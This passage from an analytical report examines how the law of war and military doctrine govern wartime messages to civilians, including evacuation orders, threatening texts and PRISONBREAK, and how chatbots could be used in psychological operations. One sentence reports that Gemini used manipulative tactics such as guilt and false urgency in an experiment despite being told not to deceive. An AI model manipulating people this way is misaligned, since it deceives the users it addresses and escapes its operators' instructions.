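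| No enlistment propaganda | Fourth Convention, 51 | Protected persons under occupation | Yes, through the Convention | Not this article |

The last column matters because lawyers disagree about whether Israel's wars with Hamas and Hezbollah are international. The ban on terrorizing civilians applies either way. The US military accepts the ban, and its law of war manual repeats the Protocol's wording almost exactly.

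### Five messages

#### A Gaza evacuation order

The December 2023 order for Nuseirat was hardly an effective warning for Saleh's family, and it does badly on all three of Lahmann's tests in their case. The family found it through a borrowed connection after shelling had begun nearby, and they could not tell whether it covered their block.

That doesn't settle whether Israel broke Article 57(2)(c), because the duty to warn applies to each attack, not each order. A court would need to know which attack followed, what other warnings people received, and whether the military could have given a better warning. Israel could argue that it sent leaflets, texts and calls as well as posts, but millions of messages elsewhere do not make up for a missing warning in Nuseirat.

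An evacuation order can give people good notice of an attack and still be part of an unlawful displacement. Whether the displacement was lawful depends on whether Israel occupied the area, which it denies; whether it had imperative military reasons; what shelter people found; and whether they could return. The buffer zone that later absorbed most of the areas evacuated in early 2025 is hard to reconcile with a duty to let people go home.

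#### "Wait for death"

The Hebrew text telling Israelis that they and their families were targets is the clearest violation of the five, if a party to the war sent it. It threatened civilians directly, and the threat was credible because missiles were falling on Israel at the time. The text asked for nothing and contained no useful warning, so its purpose was obviously to spread terror.

The main uncertainty is who sent it. IHL binds Iran and anyone acting on its instructions or under its control, but a forger with no link to the war might have broken only ordinary criminal law. The May 2026 texts are a harder case because some offered work, so a court would have to decide whether the threats were mainly meant to terrify people or to support recruitment.

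#### The prayer-app notice

The first BadeSaba notifications were probably lawful. They urged soldiers to defect, which a warring party may do, and they could also lawfully encourage civilians to oppose the government. Analytics Insight's *US–Israel Strikes* reports that one message told "oppressive forces" that laying down their weapons or changing sides was the only way to save their lives. This threatens soldiers but lets them surrender, so it is not a forbidden threat to kill everyone who gives up.

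The answer would change if the promised amnesty was a trap. The reported second round of messages listed gathering places for protesters, which also raises a question about the duty of constant care. It would matter whether the sender checked that those places were away from planned strikes, and whether it considered the risk from the security forces.

#### The fake UAE alert

The text from "MOI" told people to report security incidents and contained no threat, so it probably did not break the ban on terror. Impersonating an interior ministry is not misuse of a protective emblem. If a party to the war sent the text only to cause confusion, sending it may well have been lawful under IHL, though illegal in the UAE.

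That could change if Iran used the reports to aim missiles at civilians, because the alert would then be part of an unlawful attack. It would also matter whether the text led people to ignore real instructions. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha say false air raid alarms could be unlawful if the sender intends them to terrorize people or drive them from their homes, but a request for reports is not obviously an alarm.

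#### The call to go to Evin Prison

The PRISONBREAK accounts could lawfully urge Iranians to oppose their government. But minutes after the strikes ended, they also told people that the area around the prison was safe and asked them to free the inmates. If Israel ran the accounts or directed a contractor that did, those messages are hard to reconcile with the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

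What the operators knew matters most. If they knew more strikes were possible, or expected guards to shoot, they were inviting civilians into serious danger. Their conduct is easier to defend if they knew the bombing was over, though unexploded bombs and armed guards would still be a risk. Apparently nobody came, but a party can fail to take care without hurting anyone. Whether bombing the prison was legal is a separate question.

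### How much the law leaves out

Lawyers on both sides of the debate condemn open threats to massacre civilians. They disagree mainly about messages like the last two, which might endanger people without threatening them.

Under the narrow reading, such messages are lawful unless a specific rule bans them. Wofford's *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* bases this reading on the Lotus principle, which holds that states may do what international law does not prohibit. The Tallinn Manual's commentary suggests that even posting lies on Twitter is permissible when civilians are the intended audience. Some military manuals also accept disinformation that provokes people to overthrow an enemy government.

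This side's best argument is that governments considered a broader ban on spreading terror during negotiations and chose a narrower one, so lawyers should not add the missing rule by interpretation. Soldiers also need rules they can apply, and a ban on harmful falsehoods would be hard to apply when each side in a war calls the other's messages lies. Such a ban might also rule out deceptions that save lives by ending a battle early.

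Katz (2021) argues in *Liar's war* that treating modern disinformation as a permissible ruse overlooks serious harm. Such disinformation can expose civilians to revenge attacks, distort information they need to survive and cause severe mental suffering. Katz also points out that "adversary" usually has a military meaning. Article 37 describes a ruse as misleading an adversary, so its permission to lie may not extend to civilians. This weakens one argument for the narrow reading, but someone who relies on the Lotus principle does not need that permission.

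Other critics of the narrow reading think existing law already gives civilians more protection. Winther finds "relatively extensive" protection and calls the law complex rather than unclear, because different rules govern wars between states, civil wars and occupations. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha also rely on existing rules, whereas Katz sees a patchwork with many gaps. The strongest argument for broader protection is that a false evacuation route can kill a family, just as a shell can, and the duty of constant care applies whichever method a military chooses.

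The broader reading is more convincing when a message is closely tied to a military operation, as the Evin posts seem to have been. Sending civilians towards a place that one's own aircraft have just bombed affects their safety as directly as many other military decisions do. The broader reading is less convincing for general propaganda, because it is hard to call that a military operation without extending the duty to almost everything a government says during a war.

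Wofford proposes a new rule for the remaining cases. It would ban operations that are directed at civilians and threaten their survival, if the threat is excessive compared with the expected concrete benefit for the war. That benefit could be political, such as weakening an enemy's international support, whereas the ordinary proportionality rule counts only military advantage. This is a serious flaw, because a government could try to justify a deadly lie about an escape route by pointing to a diplomatic gain.

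### When a machine writes the message

These rules apply equally whether a person or a machine wrote the words. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha mention generative AI's vast possibilities for misleading content, but the limits they describe are the same for every channel. Automation mainly changes how lawyers would prove a violation and how a military could prevent one.

#### Proof of purpose

A language model may leave better evidence of purpose than an officer with a phone. Its instructions could show whether an operator asked for clear evacuation advice or for messages that would make parents panic. Its logs could also show whether the operator rejected gentler drafts, though an intelligence service could delete them. Logan and Coble similarly used Russian soldiers' own posts to argue that drone attacks in Kherson were meant to terrorize civilians.

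Assigning blame is harder when a model generates threats without being instructed to. At Galić's trial, the judges held that recklessness was not enough for the crime of terror. An officer who knew that a model occasionally made threats, but did not want it to, would probably lack the necessary intent. A court could infer intent if the officer read the threats and left the model running, since the judges inferred Galić's intent partly from his failure to stop attacks he knew about.

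This problem could arise in practice. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as guilt and false urgency, even when told not to deceive. These tactics are not threats of violence, but the result shows that an instruction does not fully control what a model writes.

#### Responsibility for what a model says

A model cannot be a party to a war, so responsibility falls on those who use it. If an army's staff run a chatbot, the chatbot's messages are the army's conduct, even if no one read them before they were sent. The army could not avoid responsibility by showing that the model did not follow its instructions, because states are also responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders.

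A state is responsible for private people, including contractors, who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but lawyers dispute how much control is necessary. If a government gives a contractor money and a general aim, and the contractor's model then generates threats against civilians, the government may deny responsibility for them. Selling a general-purpose model to the contractor would not normally make the seller's government responsible for the messages.

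#### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Costa Rica considers this duty binding on every state and applies it to cyber methods, but not all states agree that it is customary law. It is unclear whether a persuasive chatbot counts as a means or method of warfare. A system built to threaten civilians probably would, and although one that only answers questions about shelters might not, a sensible military would review it too.

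A lawyer can read a leaflet before an aircraft drops it, but cannot read a million conversations that have not happened yet. The review would have to test a sample. If testers find no unlawful message in a sample, a common statistical approximation gives the highest rate that is still plausible, with about 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of test conversations

After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 unlawful conversations in every million. Lowering that limit to 10 per million would take 300,000 clean tests. These estimates hold only if the testers behave like frightened civilians under fire, which they probably would not. The military would therefore have to keep checking the model after deployment and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

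The Lieber Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, may provide specialist guidance. It lists a manual on the international law applicable to AI in warfare among its research projects.

#### Privacy

IHL has few rules on collecting people's data to persuade them, but human rights law restricts it more. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and the treaty continues to apply in wartime. Buying location records or stealing a customer list to personalize messages could well violate Article 17.

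It is unclear whether a state owes this duty to people abroad. Courts have generally required some control over the territory or the person. Under this traditional test, someone in an occupied town has a much stronger claim against the occupying army than someone in Tehran whose data the same army has stolen. Some scholars argue that control over a person's data or communications should be enough. The United States and Israel dispute that the Covenant binds them outside their territory at all.

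The recipient's own government has duties too. Van Benthem's *Information Operations under International Law* distinguishes a state's negative obligation not to violate people's rights from its positive obligation to protect those rights against others. If Lebanon's mobile operators sold customer data to advertisers, as press reports cited by SMEX claimed, their subscribers could ask why Lebanon had allowed it. They would not need to prove who sent the texts or that a foreign state owed them any duty.

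## How military doctrine governs messages to civilians

The law of war lets an army tell enemy civilians many kinds of lies, but NATO's 2014 doctrine requires psychological operations to be based on true information. Doctrine, a military's official guidance on how its forces should work, can be stricter than the law because a commander needs people to believe later messages.

Doctrine is also easier to set aside than law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, the main American manual on the subject, requires commanders to follow doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. They cannot make such an exception to the legal ban on terrorizing civilians. An officer who ignores doctrine may lose a command, but ignoring it is not in itself a war crime.

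The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual sets out how the department's lawyers interpret that law. It treats propaganda aimed at civilians as generally lawful, so many of the limits on American messages come from doctrine, policy and domestic law.

### Which manuals are in force

The Joint Chiefs' manual dates from 2014, and newer joint guidance is largely closed to the public. By March 2025 the manual no longer appeared in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of current publications. The chart lists a different manual, JP 3-53, which readers can open online only with a military access card. DefenseScoop's *DOD publishes revised doctrine on information* reports that the Pentagon also withheld a broader manual on information that it issued in 2022. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reported that the 2022 manual replaced the earlier doctrine on "information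 operations" and that the military planned to drop that term from its dictionary.

The Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), a controlled document, sets the Pentagon's policy on psychological operations. The Department of War ordered that it be revised by the end of September 2026 to restore the older name, "psychological operations".

The US Army reissued its special operations manual on 26 June 2025, replacing the January 2014 edition, according to Small Wars Journal's *New FM 3-05 Delivers on the Promise to Streamline & Integrate* (2025). Britain has withdrawn the 2014 NATO doctrine as out of date. NATO's *AJP-10.1 Information Operations* (2023) cites a newer version of the alliance's psychological operations policy than the 2014 doctrine does. The most detailed public rules are therefore about 12 years old and predate modern chatbots. The restricted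 editions may differ.

### From objective to assessment

The American manual divides the work into seven phases. For example, a US commander might want civilians to keep off a bridge for three days while troops cross it.

| Phase | In the bridge example | What software could do | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Get drivers to use another road | Search old plans and draft options | Whether the aim is worth pursuing, and who has authority to approve it |
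| Target audience analysis | Find out who uses the bridge and why | Sort traffic data and translate local posts | Which groups the military may address |
| Series development | Choose a mix of texts, radio and leaflets | Suggest a mix and a timetable | Whether the other road is safe |
| Product development and design | Write the messages and try them out | Write and translate many versions | Whether local people understand them |
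| Approval | Review the whole set | Flag errors and forbidden themes | Whether to send it |
| Production, distribution and dissemination | Send the texts and broadcast the warning | Send messages and answer questions | When to start and stop |
| Assessment | Count vehicles on the bridge | Count them in drone video | Whether the messages caused the change |

Before any messages can reach the public, the commander responsible for the region submits a "program" to the Pentagon. It sets out the objectives, audiences and media, the themes to stress or avoid, and how openly the United States will acknowledge the messages. Other government agencies comment on the program, and the defense secretary normally approves it as part of a larger military plan. The commander still needs an execute order before sending anything.

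Staff then prepare a "series", a set of messages and actions aimed at one audience for one objective. The commander of the unit that wrote the series reviews it before it goes up the chain to whoever has final approval authority. The secretary can delegate that authority to commanders in the field. Both the American manual and NATO's doctrine favour approval at the lowest suitable level, because delay can make a message useless, as when a warning about the bridge arrives after the troops have crossed it.

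Approval is the hardest phase to reconcile with a chatbot. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, approval comes before production, which works for a leaflet because its text is fixed. But if a driver texted back to ask whether an ambulance could cross, a language model would write an answer that no commander had seen.

One solution would be to supervise the model like a soldier. The manual also covers face-to-face contact with residents, where a commander can't approve every sentence in advance. The commander could approve the model's instructions and a short list of topics, and have it pass all other questions to a person. This would probably work for questions about a bridge closure. It would be riskier for political arguments, because a soldier with poor judgement may mislead a village, while a faulty model can repeat the same mistake to everyone who writes to it.

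Software could also make weak research look strong. The British additions to NATO's doctrine rank audience research in three tiers. In the top tier, researchers might spend six months in the country testing a hypothesis in the local language. In the middle tier, a soldier might ask a baker what would influence his neighbours. Results from the lowest tier, which includes internet research, count only as "assumed information". The answers of a model asked to play an Iranian driver would belong in that tier, however convincing they sounded. Staff may be tempted to rely on them in enemy territory, where researchers can't easily interview people.

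### Which audiences, and in whose name

American psychological operations may address foreign audiences, whether enemy, friendly or neutral, in peacetime as well as in war. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, describes its information operations in more than a dozen countries as "persistent", according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025). NATO's political council approves the audiences for the alliance's information activities.

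The U.S. military may not direct psychological operations at Americans. In a disaster, the soldiers who conduct them can broadcast safety information in the United States, but a civilian agency normally supplies the themes and approves the content. This work does not count as a psychological operation.

This distinction is hard to maintain online. A text to an Iranian phone number will mostly reach people in Iran, but a Persian-language chatbot on Telegram could easily end up arguing with an Iranian American in Los Angeles. Asking users where they live would help, but collecting that information could endanger those in Iran.

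Under the American manual, the government can acknowledge a message immediately, later or never, as the approved program specifies. It can also attribute a message to an allied country that agrees. The manual's list of options doesn't include falsely attributing a message to someone who hasn't agreed, which doctrine calls a black operation.

Under US law, an attempt to influence conditions abroad is covert action if the government means to hide its role, and it requires a formal finding by the president. Traditional military activities are exempt. A 2019 law put clandestine military operations in the information environment in that category, so the defense secretary can approve some hidden messages without a presidential finding. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, which predates that law, the military's main instruction on these operations does not authorize covert ones.

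Practice has been looser than the public rules suggest. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese-made COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines, an American ally. DefenseScoop reported that the campaign began in 2020 under President Trump and continued for months under President Biden. Officials had either approved the false identities under unpublished rules or failed to enforce the published ones.

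#### Truthfulness

NATO requires true information for a practical reason, which is that lies make later messages less credible. The requirement does not rule out selective truth, such as publicizing an enemy's real crimes while ignoring one's own.

The American manual is less categorical. Reviewers check the accuracy of the persuasive arguments in a series of messages, but the manual also lists support for military deception among the uses of these operations. A commander could therefore use messages to mislead an enemy about where troops will attack, and civilians might also act on those messages.

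The British text adds that history shows black campaigns are generally less successful than openly acknowledged ones. This may be true, but historians are more likely to hear about black campaigns that were exposed, since one that worked perfectly could still be secret.

### Israel, Russia, China and Iran

Much less official doctrine is public for the other states whose messages have appeared in recent wars. Knowledge of their doctrine comes from their own statements and their opponents' accounts, and the two kinds of source deserve different weight.

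| State | From its own officials or documents | From opponents or outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Unit 504 of military intelligence calls and texts civilians; the founder of Mossad's influence branch has described its work | Citizen Lab's researchers attribute the PRISONBREAK accounts to Israel, which denies spreading the Evin images |
| Russia | A 2011 Defence Ministry paper includes mass psychological pressure on a population in its definition of information war | OpenAI describes covert "false front" operations |
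| China | Military regulations name "three warfares": public opinion, psychological and legal | American researchers describe GoLaxy's persona system from leaked company documents |
| Iran | Leaders speak of a "soft war", mainly meaning Western influence on Iranians | Israeli police attribute recruitment texts to Iranian intelligence |

Governments often present these concepts as a response to what their enemies do, and the US Army does the same. *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (Wasickanin, 2026) argues for reform on the grounds that adversaries are outmanoeuvring the United States. A government's description of a concept as defensive is therefore weak evidence that its forces only defend.

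Israeli officials have said the most about deception. Before the 2026 war with Iran, Israeli generals moved their cars from their usual spaces so that spies would not notice them working late. American warplanes in southern Israel served as a distraction while Israel prepared its own jets in the north. Doron Hadar, a reserve colonel who helped lead Israel's influence operations, told NPR that the usual aim is to make a rival think "the moment is not coming soon", according to Michigan Public. These tricks target enemy commanders, so they reveal little about what rules Israel has for messages to civilians.

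Darren Linvill, who helped expose PRISONBREAK, told NPR that Israel combines its psychological and military operations in a single campaign. Under American doctrine, planners are also supposed to coordinate messages with combat from the start, so this integration is not distinctively Israeli. If Linvill is right about the Evin posts, Israel's approach differed in using false identities to send civilians towards a place it had just bombed.

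### Buying AI for influence

US Special Operations Command, which supplies most of the military's active-duty specialists in psychological operations, wants software that can do much of their work. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a list of technology that the command hoped to buy over the next five to seven years, including "agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles", meaning several language models that divide up a task and work with little supervision. The stated aim is to increase the scale of influence operations.

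The document gives speed as a reason, because the online world "moves too fast" for service members to keep up. It also mentions influencing foreign audiences "in real time" and suppressing "dissenting arguments". Suppressing arguments could mean answering an opponent's claims, which is ordinary counter-propaganda, or something more troubling, such as drowning out real Iranians or Lebanese with invented ones. The published quotations don't show which the command meant.

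Spokesman Dan Lessard told *The Intercept* that the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI require human oversight and decision-making, and that the command does not target the American public. His answer leaves open whether a person would approve every message, a sample of messages or only the system. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of buying a system that reacts in real time.

The document is a wish list and does not show that the command bought such a system or used one on civilians. According to Wasickanin, the Army's revised psychological operations course, whose first class graduated on 2 April 2026, already uses AI to help students generate solutions quickly. But the course has moved away from messages to large populations and towards influencing enemy commanders' decisions. The U.S. Army Special Warfare Center and School's *Information Warfare (IWar)* also describes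 the planned branch's purpose as manipulating enemy troops, systems and decision makers. The Army has since dropped the name "Information Warfare" in favour of "Psychological Operations".

Special Operations Command wants machines that can address more people, while the Army's new officers spend less of their training on mass audiences. A commander could end up with a model that produces many messages in Persian and few people who can tell whether they make sense.

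#### What suppliers allow

AI companies' terms limit some of this work, though less than they once did. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024. That June, Anthropic loosened its rules for selected government agencies that analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its ban on disinformation campaigns. Later contracts may differ, and governments seldom publish them in full.

A ban on disinformation would rule out PRISONBREAK's fake accounts, but not a truthful evacuation text sent in an army's own name. Cases between these two are harder to judge, such as an accurate message that hides its sender. A supplier would also have trouble checking what a military did with a model on a classified network.

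The Trump administration has clashed with Anthropic over military use of its model, Claude. Omer Benjakob, an Israeli cybersecurity reporter, told NPR that Israel is probably further along than the United States in building independent military AI, partly to avoid such a clash. He imagined an Israeli officer worrying that the army could lose access to Claude because of a protest in San Francisco. A military with its own model would no longer have to follow a supplier's terms, only its own government's rules.

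### Dilemmas that approval does not settle

*Balancing act* (Jasper, Lokhorst and Rademaker, 2023), a study for the Royal Netherlands Army, examined messages that pass every review but still trouble the people who send them. The researchers interviewed military practitioners from five European countries and had experts discuss four invented scenarios. These raised six dilemmas, which concerned conflicting values, effects beyond the intended audience, privacy, the choice of audience, dehumanization, and operations that fall between peace and war.

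Participants in the study thought it paradoxical that commanders face tighter controls on influencing people than on using force. The American manual quotes a similar complaint from the historian Philip Taylor, who asked whether persuading an enemy to drop his weapon could really be worse than shooting him.

Taylor's comparison is fair for an appeal to surrender but works less well for messages to civilians, whom an army is not allowed to shoot. Officers also have more practice estimating the damage from a bomb than from a rumour, which people can pass on for weeks. Tighter control therefore makes sense for political persuasion, but it can be dangerous for warnings, because delays in approval give people less time to leave.

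The most common dilemma concerned data. To prepare for a mission, an army may want to study millions of people before any war has begun. Jasper and colleagues distinguish using this data as a source for understanding a population from using it as a weapon against particular people. They also found that the Netherlands had given up exemptions for military operations that European privacy law allows, which left its forces more restricted than that law required.

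In the largest experiment, personal data made a chatbot only slightly more persuasive, so persuasion is a weak reason to collect such data from a whole population.

Choosing an audience also raises a moral problem. British doctrine defines audience analysis partly as a search for "vulnerability", and according to the Dutch study, exploiting people's vulnerabilities can deprive them of meaningful choices. An officer who decides to frighten parents because fear makes them easier to influence is no longer treating them as people who can weigh an argument.

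Automation could make this easier to ignore. The Israeli caller who told Mahmoud Shaheen to evacuate his neighbours in Gaza had to listen to him plead for more time, but an officer supervising 10,000 automated conversations might see only a chart of how many people complied.

### Would doctrine's measures detect a real effect?

The American manual requires every program to have measures of performance, such as the number of leaflets dropped, and measures of effectiveness, such as more surrenders or greater civilian cooperation. NATO's doctrine also requires staff to record how an audience thinks and behaves before sending any messages. This approach is better than counting clicks because it measures changes in what people do.

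A before-and-after comparison cannot separate a message's effect from the effects of other events in the same period. The manual acknowledges that outside events affect behaviour and recommends combining polls, focus groups and intelligence, but its section on assessment does not call for a comparison group.

Small effects are hard to detect even with a comparison group. Suppose 32% of people leave a district that got an evacuation text, and 30% leave a similar district that did not. If staff surveyed 1,000 people from each district, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points, so they would usually miss the 2-point effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need to survey about 8,400 people from each district, and more if neighbours tend to decide together.

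Doctrine's measures can still detect a large, immediate effect on a specific action. If traffic on the bridge fell from 900 vehicles a day to 40 the day after the text, and nothing else had changed, the commander could reasonably credit the message. The measures are much worse at detecting a gradual loss of faith in a government during a war.

The manual's own success stories don't separate the effect of messages from other causes. In 2012 a five-person American team helped prepare five radio messages in Guatemala about a joint operation against drug smugglers. The manual credits the messages with changing the smugglers' routes within weeks. But the same operation was intercepting boats and seizing cocaine, which also gave the smugglers a reason to change routes.

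In Afghanistan, an American task force reported that its messages had confused insurgents and that many chose not to fight, but ground troops and intelligence units were working against the same insurgents at the time. The task force had a team of social scientists and analysts who used polls and focus groups to track how opinion changed. To show whether the messages caused the change, the team would have needed comparable groups who had not received them.

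General Bryan Fenton, then head of Special Operations Command, told lawmakers in 2025 that the US national security apparatus deserved an "F" for information operations, according to DefenseScoop. Writing messages faster won't improve these operations if nobody can tell which messages work.

Software could make it easier to run better tests, because it can assign versions at random and record who received which. Withholding a life-saving warning to create a comparison group would be indefensible. But a military could randomly vary the wording of a warning, as researchers did with emails to Russians, or choose at random which towns get a non-urgent message first. Randomizing by town would be more reliable than by person, because people forward texts to their neighbours.
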